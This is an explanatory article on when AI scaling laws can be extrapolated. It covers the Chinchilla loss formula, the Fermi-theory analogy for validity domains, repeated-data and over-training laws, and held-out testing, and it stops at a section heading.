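# When AI scaling trends can be extrapolated: telling regime boundaries from real limits

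## Background: scaling laws, validity domains and the two ways a trend can end

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve to estimate how well a much larger model will perform before they train it. Forecasters extend other curves in the same way, such as the growth over time in models' time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts). All these forecasts assume that the curve continues beyond the data it was fitted to.

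A scaling trend can end in two ways. Something the formula left out may start to matter, and progress may then continue on a different curve. Or the quantity itself may reach a limit. The plotted points can look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of where the formula came from.

### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its training loss measures the average error of those predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over every token in the text. A loss of 1.94 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero, because that would require certainty about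 every token and the preceding text doesn't always determine what comes next. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of "the cat jumped on the", which narrows down the next word considerably but leaves more than one possibility.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training changes to reduce the loss. D is the number of training tokens. C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP. Any two of these roughly determine the third. For each token, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about two operations per parameter to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, so C ≈ 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann,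 Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked this estimate against a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found it accurate to about 10%. For Chinchilla, the model introduced in that paper, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this estimate.

### Power laws and the standard formula

A power law has the form y = ax^k. For example, the area of a square is its side length to the power 2. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + k log x. So on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent k.

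Kaplan's team found lines like this for the loss of language models, holding across eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little over two in data. The slopes were so shallow that doubling the number of parameters only multiplied the loss by 0.95. With the fitted exponent of 0.050 for compute, halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Small deviations therefore matter even when a plot looks straight. A loss 3% above such a line is barely visible, but bringing it down to the line would take 1.8 times the compute.

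A pure power law also falls towards zero forever, which loss cannot do. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and wrote that their trends had to level off eventually because natural language has some unpredictability of its own. The form now in general use, from Hoffmann and colleagues, puts the levelling-off into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The fit used more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data that works out as 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Here is what the same constants give for some other combinations:

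| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.87 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 |

(Every row lies outside the range of the fit, so the table illustrates the formula and forecasts nothing about real models.)

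When the formula includes a floor, plotting the raw loss on logarithmic axes no longer gives a straight line, but plotting the loss minus the floor does, provided that only one resource is limiting the model. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the floor can't be observed directly and that an error in estimating it also distorts the exponent.

The floor, E, can also change with the data and the fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refit the law on C4, a different collection of web text, and forced the two exponents to be equal. This gave about 1.87 for E and 0.353 for both exponents. The constants in the 2020 laws also depend on how the researchers split text into tokens.

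### Fermi's theory and the range over which a theory holds

An effective theory, in physics, is a description that is accurate within a stated range of conditions and leaves out what is negligible there. Galileo's rule that falling bodies gain speed at a constant rate is a simple example. It leaves out the weakening of gravity with height, so the rate it assumes is 1% too high at about 32 kilometres up.

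Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of the weak force is more instructive, because anyone who knew its one constant could work out that it had to fail. The weak force lets a neutron turn into a proton while emitting an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated this as happening at a single point, with a strength set by one number, now called Fermi's constant. *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective* (2015) notes that he assumed no particle that carries the force, unlike electromagnetism, which has the photon. The theory worked very well. *The Higgs Boson and its Physics* (2023) reproduces a plot of decay data in which the measured points fall almost exactly on the straight line it predicts.

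The force does have a carrier, though, the W boson, with a mass of 80.4 GeV (a GeV is a unit of energy and, by E = mc², of mass; a proton has a mass of about 0.94). In the fuller theory, exchanging a W contributes a factor g²/(M² − q²), where M is the W's mass, g is the strength of its coupling to other particles and q is the energy that passes between them. When q is tiny, the factor is approximately g²/M², which is Fermi's constant up to a numerical factor. The leading correction, as a fraction of this constant, is (q/M)². For the 1.3 MeV available in neutron decay, the correction is about three parts in ten billion, too small for any experiment of the 1930s to detect. It reaches 1% at 8 GeV, 10% at 25 GeV and about 100% at 80 GeV. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) describes how the reaction rate, which climbs rapidly with energy in Fermi's theory, flattens out in high-energy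 collisions.

The validity domain of a fitted regularity is the range of conditions within which it predicts with a stated accuracy. Fermi's theory is valid up to about 8 GeV if predictions must be accurate to within 1%, and up to about 25 GeV if 10% is enough. Whether the theory "still holds" at 20 GeV therefore depends on the accuracy required. The W boson was a neglected variable, meaning a factor whose effect was too small to notice in the data behind the theory and which was therefore missing from its formula.

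Decades before anyone detected the W boson, physicists could see that Fermi's theory must fail. Fermi's constant has units of one over energy squared, so the predicted strength of a reaction grows as the square of the collision energy. *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (Quigg and Shrock, 2009) calculates this for a neutrino striking an electron. The main part of the amplitude (the number whose square gives a probability) is the constant times the energy squared, divided by π√2. Because probabilities cannot exceed one, neither can this part of the amplitude, and it reaches one at about 620 GeV. A stricter version of the same rule gives a lower figure, and *Probing New Physics* reports that a different kind of correction pointed to about 300 GeV, so a fair summary of the limit is a few hundred GeV.

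The W boson's mass turned out to be about 80 GeV, below the energy at which Fermi's theory contradicts itself. The two energies differ because Fermi's constant fixes only the ratio of g² to M², where g is the carrier's coupling and M is its mass. A strongly coupled carrier could have been heavy, but the W has a g of about 0.65, so it is lighter. The contradiction therefore set an upper limit on the energy at which the theory could fail, but didn't guarantee that the theory would hold up to that limit.

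The theory also had a problem at a much lower energy. *The Charm of Theoretical Physics (1958-1993)* (2017) recounts how Ioffe and Shabalin in 1967, and Low in 1968, compared the theory's higher-order corrections with measurements on particles called kaons. To agree with the data, the corrections had to stop growing at about 3 GeV, some two hundred times lower than 620 GeV. At that energy the theory was missing a fourth quark, charm, which experimenters found in 1974.

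Adding the W boson by hand fixed the neutrino reaction but created new contradictions in others, such as the production of W boson pairs. According to Quigg and Shrock, a Higgs boson or something else new had to appear by around 1,000 GeV. Experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012, at a mass of 125 GeV.

### Regime boundaries and real limits

A regime boundary is the point where a fitted trend stops holding because something it left out starts to matter, though progress may continue on another curve. For example, a baker might find that working twice the hours produces twice the loaves. This rule holds until the oven is full. The rule left out oven space because there had always been enough, and with a second oven the number of loaves can rise again.

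A real limit is a bound on the quantity itself that holds for any method, within stated assumptions. For example, a kilogram of oranges yields less than a kilogram of juice. A better press can bring the yield closer to that bound but not past it, assuming no water is added. The limit depends on such assumptions, but people who announce limits often leave them unstated.

Fermi's theory involves both a real limit and a regime boundary. Probabilities cannot exceed one, and no later theory has lifted that limit. The 620 GeV figure is only the energy at which Fermi's formula would have reached the limit, and better physics changed the formula before that point. Physical processes continue above 620 GeV, but Fermi's formula is no longer useful there.

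The loss formula can produce the same confusion. Suppose a laboratory trains models of 70 billion, 700 billion and 7 trillion parameters, always on 1.4 trillion tokens. If the formula holds, their losses will be 1.94, 1.89 and 1.87, approaching 1.85. The laboratory could mistake 1.85 for a limit on all language models, when it applies only to those trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With ten times the data, the 700-billion-parameter model would already get below it. E is a better candidate for a real limit, since no predictor can beat the unpredictability of the text. But E bounds the loss on only one kind of text, and it doesn't establish what a model with that loss can do.

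### Two opposite errors

One error is to extend a law past its domain. Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own 2020 scaling laws would contradict each other. Loss fell with compute as C^−0.050. But under their rule for splitting compute between model size and data, the amount of training data grew so slowly that their separate data law limited the fall to C^−0.03. The two curves cross near 10²⁴ FLOP, at about 10¹² parameters and a loss of about 1.7. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a loss below the minimum set by the data law. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way and concluded that the laws must break down at or before the crossing. As with Fermi's theory, the calculation gave only the latest point of failure, and the rule for splitting compute failed sooner.

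The opposite error is to take the end of a domain for the end of progress. The same paper comes close to it, though openly as a conjecture: perhaps the crossing marks the point where these models have extracted all the reliable information that text contains, so that 1.7 estimates the entropy of language itself. Nothing in the fits favours that reading over the duller one that two approximate formulas had run out. (The later estimate of 1.69 for E looks like support, but the two numbers come from different texts cut into different tokens.)

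Physics has a larger example from the 1950s, when in every theory of the relevant type that anyone had studied, the strength of the interaction grew without limit at high energy. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau concluded that all such theories were inconsistent, and declared that for the strong nuclear force the approach was "dead and must be buried, although of course with deserved honor". *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025) credits him with being right about electrodynamics, which is incomplete on its own, but argues that he was wrong to generalize from the known theories to all possible ones. Physicists later found theories in which the interaction weakens at high energy, including the accepted theory of the strong force.

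Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that "loss follows a power law in compute" is a falsifiable claim, and that a loss curve that stopped falling would refute it. That seems right, but the refutation would show only that the formula is wrong. We would need separate evidence to tell whether another training recipe could push the loss lower.

The two errors also have different consequences. Extrapolating a trend too far leads a developer to fund the wrong training run or trust a safety result in untested conditions. Declaring a limit too early leaves people unprepared for models they had ruled out.

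### Where the comparison with physics is weak

Physical theories often come with an advance estimate of their error and a cutoff beyond which they cannot be right. Fermi's theory had a cutoff because the units of its constant involve energy, and once physicists knew the W boson's mass, they could calculate the theory's error at any energy. Most AI scaling laws have neither because they are curve fits. A fitted exponent of 0.34 doesn't show at what scale it should change, and the formula has no next term that could be used to estimate the error. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules, and hoped for a similar underlying theory. Without one, they wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

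Theory has helped more with the shape of the formula than with its numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues motivate their two power-law terms with results for simpler settings, where exponents of about one half would be natural, but their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. They also found slight curvature in their data, which they left for later work. Straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs had different slopes.

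*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and tested it on larger, held-out ones. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, and it includes no estimate of how large the error would be. Zhao argues that scaling laws are regularities of a controlled family of experiments, which can hold for several orders of magnitude and then fail at a new bottleneck, such as a shortage of good data.

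Theory can give the boundary in advance for some models simple enough to solve. Zhang's *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories* applies methods from particle physics to a toy learner that fits T examples with N fixed random features. If the variation in the input data follows a power law, so does the learner's error. With suitable tuning, the error falls as N grows until N reaches about T, then goes flat. The neglected variable that moves this boundary is the number of examples. But deep networks, unlike the toy learner, change their features during training. For a real language model, the boundary has to be found by experiment, starting with the conditions of the original fit.

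## Recording the conditions under which a law was fitted

A domain record is a list of the conditions under which a scaling law was fitted. It gives the range of every quantity the researchers varied, the value of everything they held fixed, and a few ratios that can move out of range unnoticed. Before trusting a prediction for a new model, a forecaster can check the model against the list.

### What the record contains

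Researchers fitting a scaling law usually vary the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the training compute, and hold a longer list of conditions fixed. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) treats every fit as conditional on the model's architecture, the kind of training data and the training recipe. The recipe includes the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the schedule for the size of the adjustments, the number of examples used for each adjustment, and any regularization (measures that discourage the model from memorizing its data). All of these conditions affect the loss, but the formula doesn't show this because the fit absorbs their effects into its constants.

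The record should also include the definitions of parameter count and loss. Some researchers count every parameter, and others leave out the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the training loss, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* used the loss on held-out text at the end of each run, and Bryant and Liu use the lowest held-out loss at any point in the run. These three losses are similar for a model that sees each text once, but they diverge when a model starts to memorize.

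Ratios need their own entries because a ratio can fall outside its fitted range while both of its parts stay inside theirs. Suppose a laboratory fits a law to models of 100 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so its runs use 2 billion to 200 billion tokens. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens is within both ranges, but its ratio of 0.2 tokens per parameter is one the laboratory never tried.

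Besides tokens per parameter, the record should include the number of passes over the same data, the numerical precision (how many bits store each parameter) and each source's share of the training data. Most scaling experiments barely vary these, so the formula omits their effects. Bryant and Liu point to a 2025 law by Kumar and colleagues that adds precision as a variable.

### Solvable models with a cutoff

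A record of the fitting conditions shows where the data ended, but the law may hold far beyond that point or fail just past it. Researchers have studied solvable models, such as Zhang's toy learner, for clues about how far a law will hold.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, generate artificial data from M hidden ("latent") features, whose importance declines as a power law from the first to the last. The learner sees T examples and has N parameters, each attached to a fixed random mixture of the features. With suitable regularization, and while N and T are both below M, its loss is approximately

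loss = k × [(1/N + 1/T)^α − 1/M^α]

where k is a constant and α depends on how quickly the features decline in importance. If M is enormous, the last term is negligible and the learner behaves like Zhang's, with the loss flattening unless N and T grow together. Each extra example lets the learner pick up roughly one more feature, and it needs one more parameter to represent that feature. There is always a slightly less important feature left to learn, until the features run out.

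Once N and T both exceed M, the loss drops to zero. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 features and more than 1,000 parameters, the loss plunges as the number of examples reaches 1,000. If the training answers contain random errors, the loss instead falls in proportion to 1/T, so passing the cutoff slows progress if α was above 1 and speeds it up if α was below 1. The fitted exponents for language models are well below 1, so such a cutoff would show up as faster improvement.

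The curve would give little warning. With α = 1 and N = T = M/10, the loss is 5% below the pure power law. This gap would be easy to miss because the term containing M is a constant, which a fit with an adjustable floor, such as E in the Chinchilla formula, would absorb.

For language models, this shows that a power law can end because of the structure of the data, even when nothing is wrong with the training. It doesn't show where the power law would end, since nobody knows the value of M for real text, or whether text has such a number at all. Maloney and colleagues noted that language-model experiments had not yet shown the new behaviour. Their result for noisy data also assumes that errors in different examples are unrelated, and they doubted that this holds for models that learn by predicting text.

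Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, ask what the exponents reveal. They distinguish two kinds of scaling:

- In resolution-limited scaling, the model predicts well near examples it has seen, so its error depends on the gaps between them. If the data vary in d independent directions, halving the gaps takes 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many when d is 10. Under smoothness assumptions the exponent is about 4/d.
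- In variance-limited scaling, the other resource is the bottleneck. More examples only average out the luck of which examples the model happened to get, and the exponent is 1 whatever the data or architecture.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that, in the models it solves, variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling occur at once rather than in separate regimes. The scarce resource has the resolution-limited exponent, and the plentiful one has an exponent of 1, so the exponents may indicate which resource is scarce. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and infers that data is the main bottleneck for its chemistry models.

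The Chinchilla formula uses the same data exponent, 0.28, whether tokens are scarce or plentiful. If language models behaved like the solvable models, the exponent would move towards 1 at very high ratios of tokens to parameters, and the formula would be wrong there. This is a weak reason to test high ratios. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the exponent of 1 with networks of about a thousand parameters, and with wide networks trained on about a hundred examples. Their 4/d rule matched artificial data closely and real images less clearly. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) calls it unclear how such theories apply to language models.

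In their image experiments, merging the labels into broader categories left the data exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed it strongly. These results are more directly useful for recording a law's data domain, because a new data mixture may change the law's slope as well as its height.

### Repeated data

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff and colleagues, tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. To describe the results, they replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller, "effective" number:

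D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant, about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed, so repeated text is worth nearly as much as new text. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of about 16 times U.

| Passes over the data | Equivalent passes' worth of fresh data | Average value of a token |
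|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 16% |

Training on the same data for up to four passes works almost as well as training on new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass on 178 billion.

The formula allows loss to level off but never to rise. In the experiments, some models, including ones trained for 44 passes over the data, got worse midway through training, and the formula badly underestimated their final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately left rising loss out of the formula because they expected proper regularization to prevent it.

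Two papers treat R* as variable. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues from a theory of linear regression that R* depends on dataset size, whereas the 2023 formula uses one constant for every size. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the formula to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which generate text by refining a whole passage in steps. On that approach, the ceiling is a property of the type of model, not of the text.

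Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, model the damage directly. They count repeated tokens at full value in the Chinchilla formula, then add a penalty for memorization. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. On their own repeated-data runs, the 2023 formula explained 58% of the variation in loss and this one explained 95%. On the 2023 paper's published runs, the figures were 87% and 94%.

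They also trained the models that each formula predicts to be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula's optimum is 700 million parameters and ten passes, which gave a loss of 3.02. The 2023 formula's optimum is 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave 2.96. The optimum for a fuller version of the new formula is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 2.88. That last model was about twice the size of the largest model in the fit, so the test was a modest extrapolation beyond the fitted sizes.

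This contradicts the 2023 advice to spend extra compute on more passes ahead of more parameters, and the cause of the disagreement is a good argument for keeping a domain record. Muennighoff and colleagues took the basic constants of their formula from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on the C4 web text rather than from their own runs. Both groups used C4, but they prepared and tokenized it differently. Lovelace and colleagues found that the borrowed constants explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 paper's single-pass runs, where repetition plays no part, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the corrected constants, the 2023 formula also favours larger models and fewer passes.

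The penalty also depends on the training recipe. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. The same change raised the fitted floor E from 1.84 to 2.05 on the same text, so E in these fits can't be purely a property of language.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) applied this law to larger compute budgets. They found that for 100 million unique tokens, the best achievable loss falls until roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rises, so extra compute appears to do harm. Lovelace and colleagues had evaluated only budgets on the falling part of the curve.

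Baron and colleagues traced part of the rise to settings that the earlier experiments had held fixed. In their runs, the best weight decay grew with model size and with the number of passes, increasing about sixfold between 4 and 64 passes. Adjusting it lowered the loss and postponed the rise, but didn't eliminate the rise in their tests. Training several separate models and averaging their predictions did eliminate it. The older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the combined recipe reached 3.27 at that budget and was below 3.20 at 10²⁰. The models were small, with at most 398 million parameters, but this is a clear case of a boundary moving when researchers varied something they had held fixed.

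*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found a comparable effect in models of the forces between atoms. When the models made 100 passes through the training data, altering the examples during training restored the power law that the models followed on fresh data.

Bryant and Liu's formula covers the same ground with a different structure:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

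The terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and memorization. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or 10.37. The formula can't exceed L₀, whereas the Chinchilla formula goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero. The two formulas nearly agree when h is small and the model sees each token once.

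Bryant and Liu tested their formula by fitting it to smaller runs and using it to predict the runs with the most compute or data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. On the 2023 repeated-data runs that used the most compute, its typical error was 6.0%, compared with 8.3% for the 2023 formula and 9.3% for Chinchilla's.

Bryant and Liu's memorization term doesn't depend on the number of passes, while Lovelace and colleagues' penalty grows with every pass. Much of the conflict comes from how the two papers define loss. Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss during a run, so a model that later deteriorates keeps its best score. Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end. A forecaster should choose between the formulas by asking whether the developer will stop training early.

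### Over-training

An over-trained model is trained on far more tokens than would give the lowest loss for its training compute. Developers accept this inefficiency because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while over-trained models can use hundreds or thousands.

Loss seems to stay near its fitted curve even at high ratios of tokens to parameters. One of the published datasets that Bryant and Liu used, from Gadre and colleagues, includes runs with up to about 640 tokens per parameter. On the runs in that dataset that used the most compute, the Chinchilla formula had a typical error of 3.7%, compared with 1.4% for Bryant and Liu's formula.

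But a model's loss doesn't measure how well it will respond to further training. Developers usually fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that heavily over-trained models respond worse to fine-tuning. So a model can have exactly the loss the formula predicts and still perform worse than expected after fine-tuning.

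Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, put numbers on a related effect in more than 450 runs. They trained small models on web text for D₁ tokens, then continued on D₂ tokens of computer code or mathematics. In other runs they enlarged the model between the stages and kept the same data. The final loss followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

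For a given first stage, loss falls as a power law in second-stage tokens. The exponent is α₂ − α₃ log D₁, where D₁ is the number of first-stage tokens, so a longer first stage makes the slope shallower.

A longer first stage also gives the second stage a better start, but according to the formula, once log D₂ exceeds α₁/α₃, additional first-stage tokens raise the final loss. A developer planning such a long second stage may do better to start from scratch.

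The evidence that the slope changes is strongest for enlarged models. When Liew and Kato doubled a model's layers, fixing the formula's slope almost tripled the prediction error. For code, fixing the slope raised the error by only about a third.

The formula's form also limits its domain. Its slope reaches zero at log D₁ = α₂/α₃, and beyond that point the formula predicts that every second-stage token would raise the loss. Liew and Kato acknowledge that their law is limited at extremely large token counts. A record of the law's domain should therefore include how long the starting model had already trained, which a formula fitted to the second stage alone would leave out.

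### A worked record: the Chinchilla experiments

Suppose a developer plans a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and wants to predict its loss from the Chinchilla formula. The table compares the plan with the original experiments.

| Item | Chinchilla experiments | Planned model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 70 million to 16 billion | 8 billion | Inside |
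| Training tokens | About 5 to 500 billion | 15 trillion | 30 times the maximum |
| Training compute | Below 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, even for the largest model on the most tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 15 times the maximum |
| Tokens per parameter at this model size | At most 63 | 1,875 | At least 30 times the maximum |
| Passes over the data | One | Depends on the unique tokens available | Check |
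| Data and tokenizer | One mixture for the main fit; 32,000-token vocabulary | Probably different | Probably outside |
| Learning-rate schedule | Smooth decay to a tenth of the peak over each run | Developer's choice | Check |
| Numerical precision | Not varied | Developer's choice | Check |
| Measured quantity | Training loss | Loss, task scores, response to fine-tuning | Inside for loss only |

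The model's size is within the range given in the first row, so by that row alone the prediction would be an interpolation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.95, almost the same as for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. For the same model trained on 500 billion tokens, the upper limit of the recorded range, it predicts 2.08. The further drop of 0.13 comes entirely from extrapolation.

That extrapolation could be off if the data exponent changes beyond 500 billion tokens. The loss would be 1.97 if the exponent there were 0.20 instead of 0.28, and 1.93 if it were 0.35. So if the token count were the only condition that differed from those recorded, a forecaster could probably use the formula to predict the loss to within 3%, but not to within 1%.

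Changing the data could matter more. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a heavily filtered version of their web text, the fitted E fell from 1.84 to 1.69 and the parameter exponent rose from 0.30 to 0.36. The 0.15 drop in E is larger than the whole improvement in question. A loss of 1.95 on Hoffmann and colleagues' data is therefore weak evidence of the loss the developer will see on another mixture.

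The record should give the number of passes over each source as well as the average, because developers often repeat their best sources more than the rest. If a developer repeats all its data evenly, passing three times over 5 trillion unique tokens, the 2023 formula counts them as 14.4 trillion fresh ones, which raises the predicted loss by only about 0.001. But *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cites an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly degraded the model.

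The developer can test the ratio of tokens to parameters with little compute. A model with 100 million parameters reaches 1,875 tokens per parameter after about 188 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/6,400 of the planned compute. Both its size and its token count lie within the original ranges. If its loss is far from the formula's prediction, the developer has found a boundary before starting the large run. Fine-tuning the same small model would give a first indication of whether over-training has made it harder to adapt.

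## Fitting the curve and testing it on larger runs

To find out whether a formula still works beyond the conditions in its domain record, a forecaster can set the largest runs aside, fit the formula to the rest, and see how well it predicts the held-out runs. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two or more candidate formulas before looking at the largest runs.
2. Fit each formula to the smaller runs.
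3. Predict the held-out runs and compare the predictions with the measurements.
4. Plot the residuals (the differences between measured and fitted values) against size, data and compute, and look for a pattern.
5. Refit on a sliding window, such as one factor of ten in compute at a time, and see whether the constants change.
6. Report the held-out error together with the distance extrapolated, for example "within 1% at ten times the compute".

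The held-out runs must be larger than the fitted ones. Bryant and Liu point out that the common practice of holding out runs at random mostly tests interpolation, because each held-out run falls between fitted runs in size.

### A worked example

Suppose the true relation between loss y and compute x, in arbitrary units, is y = 1.7 + 2x^(−0.3). A forecaster who doesn't know this measures the loss at x = 1, 10 and 100 and gets 3.70, 2.70 and 2.20.

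The forecaster first tries a pure power law, with no floor. The best fit to the logarithms of the three values has an exponent of 0.113 and explains 98.5% of their variation, but the measured losses are 1.8% above the line at both ends and 3.6% below it in the middle, as they would be if the true curve were flattening.

The sliding window shows the same thing. Between two points a factor of ten apart, the local exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their losses. It is 0.136 in the first decade (factor of ten) and 0.089 in the second, whereas a pure power law would give the same value in both. If the forecaster ignores this and extends the second decade's power law, the predictions go wrong quickly:

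| x | True loss | Extended power law | Error | True local exponent over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.70 | Fitted | 0.136 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 | Fitted | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 1.79 | −8% | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 1.83 | 1.46 | −20% | 0.029 |

The prediction falls below the floor of 1.7 at about x = 1,800. By x = 10,000 it is 1.46, which no amount of compute could reach on this curve. The exponent was already drifting in the first three measurements, which was the warning sign.

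The exponent drifts because the floor makes up a growing share of the loss. At any point on this curve, the local exponent is 0.3 times the fraction of the loss above the floor. That fraction is 54% at x = 1 and 23% at x = 100.

If the measurements are exact, adding an adjustable floor to the formula solves the problem, because three points determine the three constants and the forecaster recovers the true curve. But this leaves no point for a test, and a 1% error in the measurement at x = 100 moves the fitted floor by about 5% and the prediction for x = 10,000 by about 3%. If the measurement were 1% too low, the floor would be 1.61 and the prediction 1.76. If it were 1% too high, they would be 1.78 and 1.89.

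### How the error grows with distance

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes a power law as the middle part of a longer curve, between a plateau where the model does little better than guessing and the floor. Within the middle part, uncertainty about the exponent matters more with each factor of ten in scale. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor is off by about 2% after one factor of ten and 7% after three. The error can grow faster if the formula has the wrong form.

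Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this growth for the Chinchilla formula. They trained 134 language models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, and held out sets of runs at increasing distances from those used for fitting. The most distant set had three models, with more parameters than the largest run in the main grid and about ten times its compute. The table gives the average error for the Chinchilla formula and for a modified formula they propose.

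| Held-out runs | Chinchilla formula | Modified formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Larger models | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| More data | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Far beyond the range in both | 5.2% | 0.7% |

Although the Chinchilla formula explained more than 99% of the variation in loss inside the fitted range, its residuals pointed to the 5% error further out. They were small in the middle of the grid and grew towards its corners, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners. This saddle shape suggests that model size and the amount of data interact. The formula has a separate term for each, which implies that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In the experiments, increasing both together reduced the loss more than the formula predicted.

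The modified formula is L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k. It reduces to the Chinchilla formula when k is 1, and any other value lets model size and data interact. The size of the improvement varied, and on a second collection of runs, called Farseer, the two formulas had almost the same error at the greatest distance (2.3% and 2.5%).

The Farseer runs also show why independent tests matter, since a formula's published accuracy depends partly on how its inventors fitted it. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced both the runs and the Farseer formula, which predicted a held-out model of 25.1 billion parameters to within 0.47%. The formula's average error over all the test models was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. But when Videau and colleagues fitted all the formulas to the Farseer runs with a single procedure, the Farseer formula's average error on the most distant models was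 2.4%, hardly better than Chinchilla's. Its error also varied widely with the choice of runs in the fit.

Some scaling laws can be extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models trained on particle-collision data, fitted to 136 combinations of model size and compute. The law was then tested on five more models, trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit, and it predicted each model's loss to within 0.7%. This is strong evidence because the five models were trained after the fit, so their results couldn't influence it. The evidence covers larger scale within one family of models, but not a change of family.

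### Broken neural scaling laws
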